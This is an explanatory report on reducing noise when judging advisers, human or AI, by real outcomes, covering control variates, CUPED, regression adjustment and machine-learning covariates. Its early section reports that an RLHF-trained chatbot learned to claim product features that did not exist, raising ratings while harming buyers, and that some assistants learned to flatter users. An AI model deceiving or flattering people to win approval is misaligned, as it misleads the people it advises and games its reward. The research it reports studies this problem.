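# Reducing noise in outcome feedback with baselines, covariates and predicted probabilities

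## Why real outcomes are noisy feedback on advice

Outcome feedback means judging an adviser, whether a person or an AI system, by what happened after somebody took the advice. The measured result, such as a shop's profit or a patient's recovery, is the outcome signal. People use it to find out how much advice helps, to train models that give advice, and to score the probabilities an adviser states. In all these uses, the advice is normally one small cause of the result among several large ones. Variance reduction techniques remove some of the variation those other causes produce, so the same number of cases gives a more precise answer. Some of these techniques developed in computer simulation in the 1950s, and experimenters and machine-learning researchers now use closely related ones.

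### The shop example

Suppose an AI adviser recommends promotion A or promotion B to each of many shops. The shop owner is the decision maker, who receives the advice and acts on it. Average quarterly profit is $102,000 under A and $100,000 under B, so A is better by $2,000 on average. All figures about the shops in this report are illustrative.

Individual shops' profits are often far from those means. Under either promotion, the variance of profit (the average squared distance from the mean) is 400. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is therefore 20, ten times the difference between the two means. If profits follow a bell curve and someone picks one A shop and one B shop at random, the B shop will have the higher profit about 47% of the time.

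Averaging over many shops reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose a coin toss decides which promotion each shop gets, and an analyst subtracts the mean profit of the B shops from that of the A shops. The standard error of that difference, which measures how widely it would vary if the analyst repeated the study many times, is the square root of 2 × 400 / n, where n is the number of shops in each group. With 100 shops in each group, the standard error is 2.8, which is larger than the effect, and B comes out ahead in about one study in four.

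Scatter differs from bias, which is the gap between an estimate's average over many repetitions and the true value. The coin-toss studies are unbiased because their results, though widely spread, centre on the true value of 2. If a bookkeeping error added 3 to every A shop's profit, the results would centre on 5, and adding more shops would not correct the error.

### Why anyone waits for outcomes

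Because outcomes are such a poor signal, one alternative is to ask people to rate the advice, which takes seconds, while measuring a quarter's profit takes three months. Developers commonly train chat assistants on such ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare candidate answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This works when the rater can check the answer on the spot. But a shop owner who rates the advice "run promotion A" on the day it is given has to guess how the quarter will turn out, and the adviser's own sales pitch influences that guess.

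There is good evidence that such guesses err in the adviser's favour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that RLHF raised human approval but not necessarily correctness, and that evaluators made more mistakes after the training than before. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. OpenAI's account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People also seem to like the flattery. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), with 1,604 participants, they rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

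In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the evaluator's guessing by showing what followed from the advice before asking for a rating. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and features. A larger language model played the customer, who had a requirement such as 8K resolution but could not see the table. They trained some chatbots on ratings the customer gave at the end of the chat, and others on ratings given after the larger model had simulated the purchase and its result.

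When the chatbot was trained on on-the-spot ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's true utility fell below zero. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid for buying a suitable product. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use either a conventionally trained chatbot or one trained with hindsight. Immediate ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the conventional chatbot and 3.69 for the hindsight-trained one. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the conventional chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight-trained chatbot's was 3.71. Mean utility was −0.16 for the conventional chatbot and 0.43 for the hindsight-trained one, and their regret rates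 were 0.64 and 0.23.

Those are big differences for a study of 200 people, and the design helps to explain them. The outcomes in training were simulated, and even in the human study they involved almost no luck, because whether a television has 8K resolution depends on its specification and not on later events. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do limited harm, because the simulator can work without seeing the chat, which leaves the chatbot no way to influence its predictions. This addresses the worry about manipulation but not how well a language model can simulate a shop's next quarter, and anyone who doubts that it can has to use real results. Real results bring a problem that Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* for advice about people's lives. Feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the horizon lengthens, and training drifts towards whatever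 signal is plentiful.

### What the noise costs

A rule of thumb from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, puts a number on that price:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

Here n is the size each group needs for a conventional test to detect a real effect 80% of the time, if the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For the shops, n is 16 × 400 / 2² = 1,600, so detecting a gain of 2% takes 3,200 shops in total.

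The 16 comes from the test's significance threshold and the chance of detecting a real effect. The test declares a difference when the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true effect one time in five, so the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it four times in five. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 times the square root of 2 × variance / n, and solving for n, gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², which is 15.7, or about 16. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the general formula and describes the rounded version as widely adopted in universities and industry. Detecting the effect nine times in ten requires a factor of 21 instead of 16, according to Lehr's table, so each group would need 2,100 shops.

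Simplifying the outcome to a yes or no does not solve the problem. Suppose promotion A raises the chance that a shop meets its sales target from 0.50 to 0.55. A yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is about 0.249 at the average of the two probabilities, 0.525. The rule then gives 16 × 0.249 / 0.05², again about 1,600 shops in each group.

Halving the effect quadruples the number of shops needed, so a gain of 1 would require 6,400 in each group. Halving the variance only halves the number, but analysts can try to reduce the variance, while they can't change how well promotion A works.

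Studies that are too small can miss real effects, and they also exaggerate the ones they find. With 100 shops in each group, a difference has to exceed about 5.5 to be statistically significant, so any study of that size that finds the benefit of A will overstate it nearly threefold. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, make the same point about advertising, where real outcomes are far noisier relative to the effect than in the invented example. Their representative campaign has to raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return, but sales per person have a mean of $7 and a standard deviation of $75. By Lehr's rule, detecting that increase would take roughly 735,000 people in each group. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, report that across 25 large field experiments the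 median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide.

An experiment in Kenya is closer to the shop example. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either an adviser built on GPT-4 or a standard business guide, then compared revenues and profits. Expecting noisy outcomes, they combined several measures of performance, adjusted for three surveys from before the experiment and pooled four from after it. Even so, the estimated average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. That interval includes both zero and 0.1 standard deviations, which is Promotion A's advantage in the shop example. The average may also combine opposite effects. According to the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact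 of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while stronger ones may have gained over 15%.

### Where the variance of 400 comes from

The analyst could have predicted some of a shop's deviation from the mean before the adviser spoke, and can explain some more of it later. In the example, the deviation has three uncorrelated parts, so their variances add up to the total of 400.

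| Source of variation | Variance | When the analyst can know it | Shops per group after removing this and the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's profit | 196 | Before the advice | 816 |
| Regional demand | 120 | After the quarter | 336 |
| Unobserved luck | 84 | Never | – |

The 196 arises because shops that did well last quarter tend to do well again. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one that the other predicts. The correlation between successive quarters is 0.7, and 0.7² × 400 is 196. An analyst can remove this part as soon as the results are in by subtracting a prediction based only on earlier records from each shop's profit.

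Regional demand is harder to adjust for because no one knows it when the adviser makes the recommendation. A wet summer or a factory closure shows up in regional figures months later, and only then can the analyst remove the 120 that regional demand contributes. This is safe as long as the promotions did not themselves change regional demand. Otherwise, it would also remove part of their effect.

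The remaining 84 comes from luck that no record captures, so it can't be subtracted, but averaging can reduce it. If the luck is independent from quarter to quarter and the promotion keeps working, averaging over a year cuts the 84 to a quarter of its size. McKenzie (2012) recommends repeated measurement for business profits in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, because they are noisy and only loosely related over time. His description also suggests that a correlation of 0.7 is optimistic. At 0.3, last quarter's profit would account for only 36 of the 400, and the study would still need 1,456 shops in each group.

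### Measuring, training and scoring

Whether a correction is good depends on what the outcome signal is for. A head office that wants to know whether A beats B needs only the average effect, and noise widens the interval around that estimate.

Training instead aims to improve a policy, the rule (usually a model) that gives each possible recommendation a probability. After each quarter, the training procedure makes recommendations more likely if high profits followed them. If a B shop happens to earn 130, the update makes the policy more likely to recommend B, even though B is the worse promotion. Such errors cancel out only over many updates. Training doesn't require an estimate of the effect of 2, but the corrections must make each update less erratic without changing the average direction of the updates.

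A correct forecast can look wrong when judged by a single outcome. If the adviser correctly gives a shop a 0.55 chance of meeting its target, the shop will still miss it 45 times in 100, on average. Evaluators therefore use a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief, and any noise correction has to preserve that property. Developers also train models on such scores. *Future-as-Label* (2026) bases rewards on how events turned out and withholds from the model any information that became known after the prediction time.

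### A precise answer to the wrong comparison

Each shop has two possible profits for the quarter, one under promotion A and one under promotion B, but only one of them happens. The other is called the counterfactual. If a coin toss assigns the promotions, the B shops' profits can be used to estimate what the A shops would have earned under B, because apart from the promotion the groups differ only by chance. Without the coin toss, the groups may also differ systematically in ways that affect profit, which statisticians call confounding.

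Suppose some owners tell the adviser that they are about to extend their opening hours, and the adviser recommends A to exactly those owners. Longer hours add 5 to profit whichever promotion runs, and nobody records them. The A shops now earn 7 more on average. With 1,600 shops in each group, the standard error is 0.7. Adjusting for last quarter's profit and regional demand lowers it to 0.3, but the estimate is still centred on 7. Adjusting for opening hours could have corrected the comparison if somebody had recorded them, but nobody can tell from the profit figures alone that anything is missing.

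Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, people who had followed the personal advice had gained 0.11 more on a well-being score than people who had not, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.15. Although fairly precise, this difference doesn't show that the advice helped, because participants chose whether to follow it. In the control group, people who followed advice about their hobbies also gained more than those who did not, by 0.17. The randomized comparison of personal advice against hobby talk showed a difference of −0.02, with an interval that included zero. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better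 for other reasons.

In advertising, the distortion can be much larger than the effect. Lewis and Rao consider an ad that breaks even if it wins over one viewer in 6,000. If the people it targets were already 10% more likely to buy (their arithmetic treats this as ten percentage points), the difference due to targeting is 600 times the difference due to the ad. *Close Enough?* (2022) tried to recover the results of 663 large randomised experiments at Facebook from detailed user records, without using the randomised results. It tried two adjustment methods, one of them a form of machine learning, and neither worked reliably. Although Lewis and Rao complain about the wide intervals from randomised trials, they still count the trials as progress because the information they add is unbiased.

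## Subtracting a quantity whose average is known

A random sample of shops can contain more than its share of strong ones. We can detect this from earlier records, but not from this quarter's profits alone. Suppose a large chain runs promotion B in 100 randomly chosen shops, and their average profit is 103. Last quarter the same shops averaged 98, while the whole chain averaged 95. The sample was already 3 ahead before the promotion began, so part of the 103 probably comes from that lead.

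Last quarter's profit can serve here as a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the outcome and has a known mean. The method subtracts a multiple of the control variate's deviation from its mean from the outcome. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, recounts a 1937 example in which a researcher named Watson wanted to know the average area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing a leaf is much faster than measuring its area, so Watson weighed all the leaves and measured the area of only a small sample. If the sampled leaves are lighter than average, their average area is probably too low as well, so the estimate should be raised.

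### The formula

Write Y for a shop's profit this quarter, X for its profit last quarter and m for the known mean of X. The analyst picks a number c, computes Y − c(X − m) for each shop and averages the results. That is the same as correcting the sample mean once:

adjusted mean = mean of Y − c × (mean of X − m)

Any fixed c leaves the estimate unbiased. Over many repeated samples the mean of X averages out at m, so the subtracted term averages zero whatever c is. The choice of c affects only the variance, which for a single shop is

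Var(Y) − 2c Cov(X, Y) + c² Var(X)

Cov(X, Y) is the covariance, the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The middle term is the gain from cancelling movements that X and Y share, and the last term is the price of bringing in X's own scatter. The gain grows in proportion to c but the price grows with its square, so there is a best value in between. The derivative with respect to c is −2 Cov(X, Y) + 2c Var(X), and setting it to zero gives

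best c = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

Putting this back into the variance leaves Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)² / Var(X). Since the squared covariance is the squared correlation times both variances, the result simplifies to

Var(Y) × (1 − correlation²)

For the shops, profit has a standard deviation of 20 in both quarters and the correlation is 0.7. The covariance is 0.7 × 20 × 20 = 280, so the best c is 280 / 400 = 0.7. The adjusted mean is 103 − 0.7 × 3 = 100.9. The adjustment removes the 196 of variance that could be predicted from last quarter's profit. This reduces the variance from 400 to 204 and the standard error from 2.0 to 1.43.

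The true mean under promotion B is 100, so the correction removed most of the error in this sample. If profits follow a bell curve, the adjusted mean is closer to the truth than the plain mean in about 65% of samples. In the rest, other luck happened to offset the head start, so removing the head start makes the estimate worse.

| Correlation | Share of variance left | Standard error with 100 shops (2.00 unadjusted) | Unadjusted shops needed for the same precision |
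|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.43 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 526 |

Because the correlation enters as a square, weak controls reduce variance very little. Glasserman's textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* equates a correlation of 0.95 with a tenfold increase in sample size, and concludes that a control needs a rather high correlation to bring substantial benefits. That standard suits computer simulation, where another thousand runs may take almost no effort. When every observation requires a shop and three months, a correlation of 0.5 is well worth using, especially if the records already exist.

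The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out, because a negative correlation makes c negative. Developers use the same subtraction when they apply baselines in training, and evaluations of poker players use it to correct for luck.

### Finding a known mean

In the shop and leaf examples, the mean of X is known because somebody recorded X for the whole population, but Y for only part of it. In simulation, the mean can be calculated mathematically. Szechtman (2003), in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation*, describes an analyst who simulates the value of a stock option while the stock's volatility keeps changing, then runs a second simulation on the same random numbers with the volatility held constant. A standard formula gives the exact mean for the constant-volatility case, so any gap between the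 second simulation and the formula is due to the random numbers, and the first simulation probably has a similar error.

The design of a study can also supply the mean. For surveys that select people with unequal probabilities, *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted count of the people in the sample. Because the survey's designer chose the probabilities, they can calculate the count's mean before contacting anyone.

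If the mean used is wrong, the estimate is biased by c times the error. Suppose the list behind the figure of 95 left out the chain's newest and weakest shops, and the correct average was 93. The analyst subtracts 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 instead of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the estimate is 1.4 too high on average. With 100 shops, the standard error is also about 1.4, so the bias is easy to overlook. Increasing the sample to 10,000 shops reduces the standard error to 0.14 but doesn't reduce the bias.

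Estimating the mean from a separate random sample is a milder problem, because it adds variance but no bias. If the 95 were an average over 1,000 other shops, the standard error would be 1.50 instead of 1.43. An experiment with two randomised groups doesn't need m, because m cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's adjusted mean from the other's. Technology companies routinely use earlier data to adjust experiments in this way, as *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* (2025) describes. The best-known version is called CUPED.

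### When c is too large

A poor choice of c can't bias the estimate as long as c is fixed in advance, but it can add noise. The control reduces the variance only if c lies between zero and twice its best value, which for the shops is between 0 and 1.4. At c = 2, the variance would be 880, more than double the original 400. At c = −0.7, which is the right size but has the wrong sign, it would be 988.

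The most common fixed choice is c = 1, which means measuring each shop's growth since last quarter. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, work out when this helps. If X and Y have equal spreads, the best c equals the correlation, so c = 1 reduces the variance only when the correlation is above 0.5. A more cautious choice, c = 0.5, reduces it whenever the correlation is above 0.25. At the shops' correlation of 0.7, c = 1 leaves a variance of 240, close to the minimum of 204. At a correlation of 0.3, it leaves 560, so comparing growth rather than profit increases the variance by 40%.

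Small errors in c matter much less. The excess variance is Var(X) times the squared distance between c and its best value, so at c = 0.6 or 0.8 the shops' variance is 208 instead of 204. Hickernell, Lemieux and Owen (2005), in *Control Variates for Quasi-Monte Carlo*, call the method forgiving for this reason. They also show that the formula for the best c assumes observations are independent random draws, and that a sample deliberately spread evenly can need a quite different value. In one case they construct, the usual c cuts the variance more than 600-fold for random points but increases it for evenly spread ones.

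### Estimating c from the same data

Analysts who don't know the mean of Y rarely know its covariance with X, so in practice they estimate c from the sample. The argument for unbiasedness then no longer holds, because it treated c as a fixed number. If the estimated c is correlated with the sample mean of X, the subtracted term doesn't average zero. The bias is −Cov(estimated c, sample mean of X), a result Lin takes from the survey statistician Cochran.

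This happens when the relation between X and Y is curved. Suppose this quarter's profit rises with last quarter's by 0.7 per unit at an average shop, 0.5 at a shop that earned 20 above the average, and 0.9 at one that earned 20 below. Samples with many strong shops then give a smaller c, so the correction is too small when it should be large. If last quarter's profits follow a bell curve, going from 100 shops to 400 cuts the bias from about 0.04 to 0.01 and the standard error from 1.43 to 0.71. The bias is inversely proportional to the sample size and the standard error to its square root, which is why Hickernell and colleagues say that people customarily ignore the bias. When X and Y jointly follow a bell curve, the relation is straight, and Szechtman notes that the estimate is then exactly unbiased.

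Ignoring the bias is reasonable when measuring one promotion once, but riskier when averaging hundreds of estimates from small samples. Averaging the estimates from 400 samples of 100 shops each would reduce the standard error to 0.07 but leave the bias at 0.04.

Sample splitting, which Avramidis and Wilson (1993) developed in *A splitting scheme for control variates*, removes this bias. The analyst divides the sample at random into two halves, estimates c in each half and uses it to correct the other half's mean. Suppose the first 50 shops average 104 this quarter and 99 last quarter, and give a c of 0.74. The other 50 average 102 and 97, and give a c of 0.66. The first half's adjusted mean is 104 − 0.66 × 4 = 101.4, the second's is 102 − 0.74 × 2 = 100.5, and their average is 100.9. Each c is estimated from shops outside the half it corrects, so it can be treated as fixed in advance.

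Splitting makes c less accurate, because c is estimated from only half the sample. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, measured both the benefit and the loss of accuracy from splitting. They estimated how much an engineer can expect to save by taking a measurement before deciding whether to maintain a structure that might fail. The control was the expected cost of the decision the engineer would make without the measurement, whose average they knew. One standard formula for the saving is equivalent to setting c = 0, and another to setting c = 1. The first did better when maintenance was cheap and the second when it was expensive, which made estimating c attractive.

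In 250 repetitions with 100 simulated measurements each, estimating c from the same measurements made the saving come out too low on average. Splitting the measurements removed this bias but gave a higher overall error, which includes both bias and scatter. An analyst who needs a single number from a small sample may therefore do better to accept the bias.

Lin mentions that the coefficient can also be estimated from older data, by regressing the most recent pre-experiment measurement on an earlier one. For the shops, this would mean regressing last quarter's profit on the previous quarter's and using the slope as c. The slope is fixed before any of this quarter's profits arrive, so the estimate is unbiased. If the relation between successive quarters is stable, the slope will also be close to the best one.

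### Several controls and regression

With several controls, the analyst subtracts a multiple of each one's deviation from its own known mean. The best multiples are the coefficients from a least-squares regression of Y on all the controls, which finds the linear prediction with the smallest total squared error. With a single control, the best c is the slope of the regression line. Glasserman's chapter shows how to picture the adjustment on a graph. The line for the 100 shops passes through their two averages, 98 and 103, with a slope of 0.7, and its height at the chain's average of 95 is the adjusted mean, 100.9. If the analyst first subtracts the known mean from each control, the adjusted mean is the regression's intercept (Portier and Segers, 2019, *Monte Carlo Integration with a Growing Number of Control Variates*).

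Lin shows that in large random samples the regression estimate is at least as precise as the plain mean, even when the true relation is not a straight line. The line then predicts less well, so it removes less variance.

Once the chain has the regional demand figures, it can use them as a second control if it knows their average over all its shops. The share of variance left is then 1 − R², where R² is the share that the controls predict together. The two controls predict separate parts of the variance, so R² is 0.49 + 0.30 = 0.79, and the standard error falls to 0.92.

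Controls that overlap contribute much less. Profit from two quarters ago might have a correlation of 0.49 with this quarter's profit and remove 24% of the variance on its own. If last quarter's profit already contains all the useful information in that earlier figure, adding the earlier figure to the regression removes no more variance, and its coefficient is zero. An analyst who subtracted both controls, each with the c that is best for it alone, would get a variance of 300, compared with 204 from the joint regression.

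Each extra coefficient also has to be estimated, and the errors add up. For data that follow a bell curve, Szechtman gives the factor by which this inflates the variance, where n is the number of observations and d the number of controls:

(n − 2) / (n − d − 2)

With 100 shops, the factor is 1.01 for one control and 2.04 for 50. If last quarter's profit is the only one of the 50 controls that reduces the variance, the result is 0.51 × 2.04 = 1.04 times the original variance, so the plain mean would have been better. With 1,000 shops, the same 50 controls would inflate the variance by only 5%.

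Standard errors may be small even when a correction is badly overfitted. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately fitted a correction with a huge number of free parameters to the same poker hands it was meant to evaluate. The standard errors became tiny and all 14 players appeared to be big winners, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. They conclude that evaluators should finalize the function used in the correction before they see the evaluation data.

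## Adjusting an experiment for what was known beforehand

Assigning shops to two groups by coin toss makes the groups alike on average, but in any single experiment one group will start out somewhat stronger. CUPED, short for controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data, corrects for this difference with records from before the experiment. Deng, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (2013) at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where one experiment can change annual revenue by millions of dollars. The usual argument for adjusting experiments by regression is older, and Lin traces it to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1932.

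### The procedure

The analyst first chooses a variable recorded before the experiment and a period over which to measure it. The variable is usually the outcome's earlier value, which for the shops is last quarter's profit. A longer period averages out more luck but includes older data. For example, in *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) adjusted one week of outcomes at Facebook with data from the three weeks before. The period has to end before the adviser recommends anything, because an owner who hears of a promotion early might hold back stock for it.

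Next, the analyst pools the shops from both groups and estimates the coefficient c, the slope of this quarter's profit on last quarter's, which is 0.7. Each shop then gets an adjusted profit:

adjusted profit = profit − 0.7 × (last quarter's profit − last quarter's average over all shops in the experiment)

If that average is 95, a shop that earned 115 last quarter and 125 this quarter has an adjusted profit of 125 − 0.7 × 20 = 111. Finally, the analyst subtracts the average adjusted profit of the B shops from that of the A shops. Here is how an experiment with 816 shops in each group might turn out:

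| | A shops | B shops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's profit | 94.4 | 95.6 | −1.2 |
| This quarter's profit | 101.5 | 100.3 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted profit | 101.9 | 99.9 | 2.0 |

The B shops were ahead before the promotions began, which hid part of A's advantage. The unadjusted difference of 1.2 (standard error 0.99) is not statistically significant, but the adjusted difference of 2.0 (standard error 0.71) is significant.

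The analyst doesn't need to know the average for the whole chain, because the subtracted figure cancels in the comparison between the groups. Since a coin toss decides which shops get promotion A, the expected gap between the groups' earlier profits is zero. The expected correction is therefore also zero, and the estimate stays centred on the true effect. Estimating c from the same data adds only the small bias that all control variates share.

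With the adjustment, the experiment needs 816 shops in each group instead of 1,600. If the head office keeps all 1,600, it can detect an effect as small as 1.4 rather than 2.

The subtracted average does matter for reporting a figure for each promotion. Without it, the two averages in the table would be 35.4 and 33.4, which are useless for working out a percentage gain. Some companies leave the B average at its raw value of 100.3 and apply the whole correction to A, which gives 102.3 and avoids having to explain why the control group's figure moved. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of practice at TikTok's owner ByteDance, shows that this method makes the group averages, and usually the percentage gain, noisier than correcting each group separately.

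### How much variance it removes

At Bing, Deng and colleagues reduced the variance by about 50%, so an experiment needed half the users or half the time. A correlation of 0.7 would give that reduction. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* expresses the gain as a multiplier, 1 / (1 − R²), which is how many times larger an unadjusted experiment would have to be to match the precision of the adjusted one. For the shops it is 1.96. The gain varies a great deal, even within one company. In a 12-week sample of Microsoft experiments, the multiplier was above 1.2 for more than 55% of the metrics in one part of a product, but 1.05 or less (a correlation of no more than 0.22) for more than 68% of the metrics in another part.

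Often there is no earlier data, or, as *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) points out, the earlier data is uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppose half the shops opened this quarter, and their profits have the same mean and variance as the other shops' profits. CUPED can't reduce the variance for the new shops, so the average variance is 302 instead of 204, and each group needs 1,208 shops.

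Rare events are hard to predict from their own past. Suppose 2% of customers buy something in a given week, and those who bought last week are five times as likely as the average customer to buy again. The correlation between the two weeks is still only 0.08, because nearly all of this week's buyers bought nothing last week. Adjusting for last week's purchases therefore removes less than 1% of the variance.

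Gains from covariates have also been modest outside the technology industry. Lin cites a review of eight social experiments in which covariates explained more than 30% of the variance only when the outcome was a standardised test score or health-care costs, and an earlier measurement was available. In Lin's example, which uses the first-year grades of 157 male students in Canada, adjusting for high-school grades lowered the standard error from 0.158 to 0.146, or about 15% less variance. Much advice concerns careers, health or study, so Bing's 50% is an optimistic estimate of what an evaluator of advice can expect.

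### One slope or two

In 2008 the statistician David Freedman published two papers criticising regression adjustment of randomised experiments, a method that includes CUPED. Textbook regression assumes that a treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome and that outcomes follow a straight line in the covariate, but random assignment guarantees neither. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, therefore dropped both assumptions. In his model, each subject has a fixed outcome under each treatment, and only the assignment is random.

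Under this model, adjustment biases the estimate in small samples and can make it less precise in an experiment of any size. The standard errors that regression software usually reports can also be too large or too small. Freedman describes an experiment with three treatments in which half the subjects are in group B and the analyst wants to compare A with C. The true variance of the estimate is 6/n, where n is the number of subjects. The software gives 8/n, or 5/n if outcomes in group B vary less, even though the comparison doesn't involve group B.

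Lin writes on a World Bank blog that people often took the critique to mean that adjustment is a bad idea. Lin replied that in large samples the problems are minor or easy to fix, and that most of the trouble comes from using one slope for both groups.

Suppose the outcome rises by 10 per unit of the covariate under treatment A and by 2 under treatment B, and the two groups are the same size. By chance, the A group's average covariate is 1 below the average for all subjects, so the B group's average is 1 above it. The right correction adds 10 to A's average outcome and subtracts 2 from B's, which raises the estimated effect by 12. A pooled slope of 6 would add 6 to A's average and subtract 6 from B's, which also raises the estimated effect by 12 because the errors in the two corrections cancel.

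Now suppose group A is nine times as large as group B. When A's average covariate is 1 too low, B's is 9 too high, and the right correction is 10 + 9 × 2 = 28. The pooled slope is 9.2, because nine-tenths of the data comes from A, and using it gives a correction of 9.2 + 9 × 9.2 = 92. This is too large because A mostly determines the slope, while most of the correction applies to B.

Lin's remedy is to estimate a separate slope in each group, which takes one extra term in the regression:

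outcome = a + effect × T + b × (X − mean of X) + d × T × (X − mean of X)

T is 1 for subjects who received A and 0 for those who received B. The last term is a treatment-by-covariate interaction, so the slope is b under B and b + d under A. Lin proved that in large samples this estimate is at least as precise as both the unadjusted estimate and the one with a shared slope, even if the true relation is curved.

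To test the remedy, Lin simulated 1,000 subjects whose outcomes tended to rise with the covariate under A and fall with it under B, then repeated the random assignment 40,000 times. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimated effect.

| Share assigned to A | Unadjusted | One shared slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
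| 50% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 40% | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.099 |

Lin chose these conditions to be difficult. With two groups and one covariate, a shared slope can do harm only if more than three-quarters of the subjects are in one group, or if the covariate covaries more with the size of the effect than with the outcome. According to Zhang and colleagues, Booking, Statsig and Walmart use a shared slope estimated from the whole sample, and at ByteDance that method more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. Such cases are rare, but a company that runs tens of thousands of experiments would see them regularly.

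For the standard errors, Lin recommends the sandwich estimator, which does not assume that outcomes are equally noisy in both groups. Zhang and colleagues tested it on real user data by randomly assigning people 10,000 times to treatments with no effect but unequal noise. With 75% of users in the treatment group, the conventional formula gave false alarms 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 25%, the rate was 2.3%, so the formula would also miss real effects. The sandwich estimator's rates were 4.6% and 4.2%.

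With separate slopes, the covariate's mean no longer cancels. The estimated effect includes that mean multiplied by the difference between the slopes, so the analyst has to estimate the mean well. Over half of ByteDance's experiments test two or more treatments against a control group. If the analyst of such an experiment compares one treatment with the control group and averages the covariate over only those two groups, the usual standard error is too small. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with three groups, this raised the false-alarm rate to between 9% and 18%. Averaging over everyone in the experiment brought it down to about 4%. When half the users were in the third group, averaging over everyone also detected 68% of real effects, compared with 36% for the two-group average with a corrected standard error.

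Freedman's point about small-sample bias is correct but rarely matters in practice. For the Canadian students, Lin estimated the bias at −0.0002 grade points, compared with a standard error of 0.146.

### Using a model's prediction as the covariate

A chain of shops knows more about each shop than last quarter's profit, such as its location, its size and how its sales vary by season. CUPAC (control using predictions as covariates), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a machine-learning model to predict the outcome from many such variables. As Lin and Crespo (2024), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, describe it, the analyst then subtracts the model's prediction from each outcome and compares the groups. (This is Zhexiao Lin, not the Winston Lin who answered Freedman.)

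Training the model on the experiment's own results is risky. Suppose a flexible model memorised every shop's profit this quarter. Its predictions would include the 2 that promotion A adds, so subtracting them from the actual profits would leave zero in both groups. A model that memorised less would remove only part of the effect, which is harder to notice.

MLRATE, which Guo and colleagues developed at Facebook, avoids this with cross-fitting, a form of the sample splitting that Avramidis and Wilson used for control variates. Each user's prediction comes from a model trained only on other users. The predictions then serve as the covariate in Lin's regression with separate slopes. If they are unrelated to the outcome, their coefficient will be near zero, so in large samples the result is no less precise than the plain difference. CUPAC subtracts the prediction in full, which fixes c at 1,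 so it doesn't have this guarantee.

Guo and colleagues tested MLRATE on 48 metrics that Facebook uses in its experiments. For each metric, they randomly split about 400,000 users into two groups that received identical treatment. The model could use earlier values of the metric and of 20 to 100 related metrics. The variance was 72–74% lower on average than with the plain difference, and 19% lower than with an adjustment for the metric's own earlier value, so most of the gain came from the single covariate that CUPED would have used.

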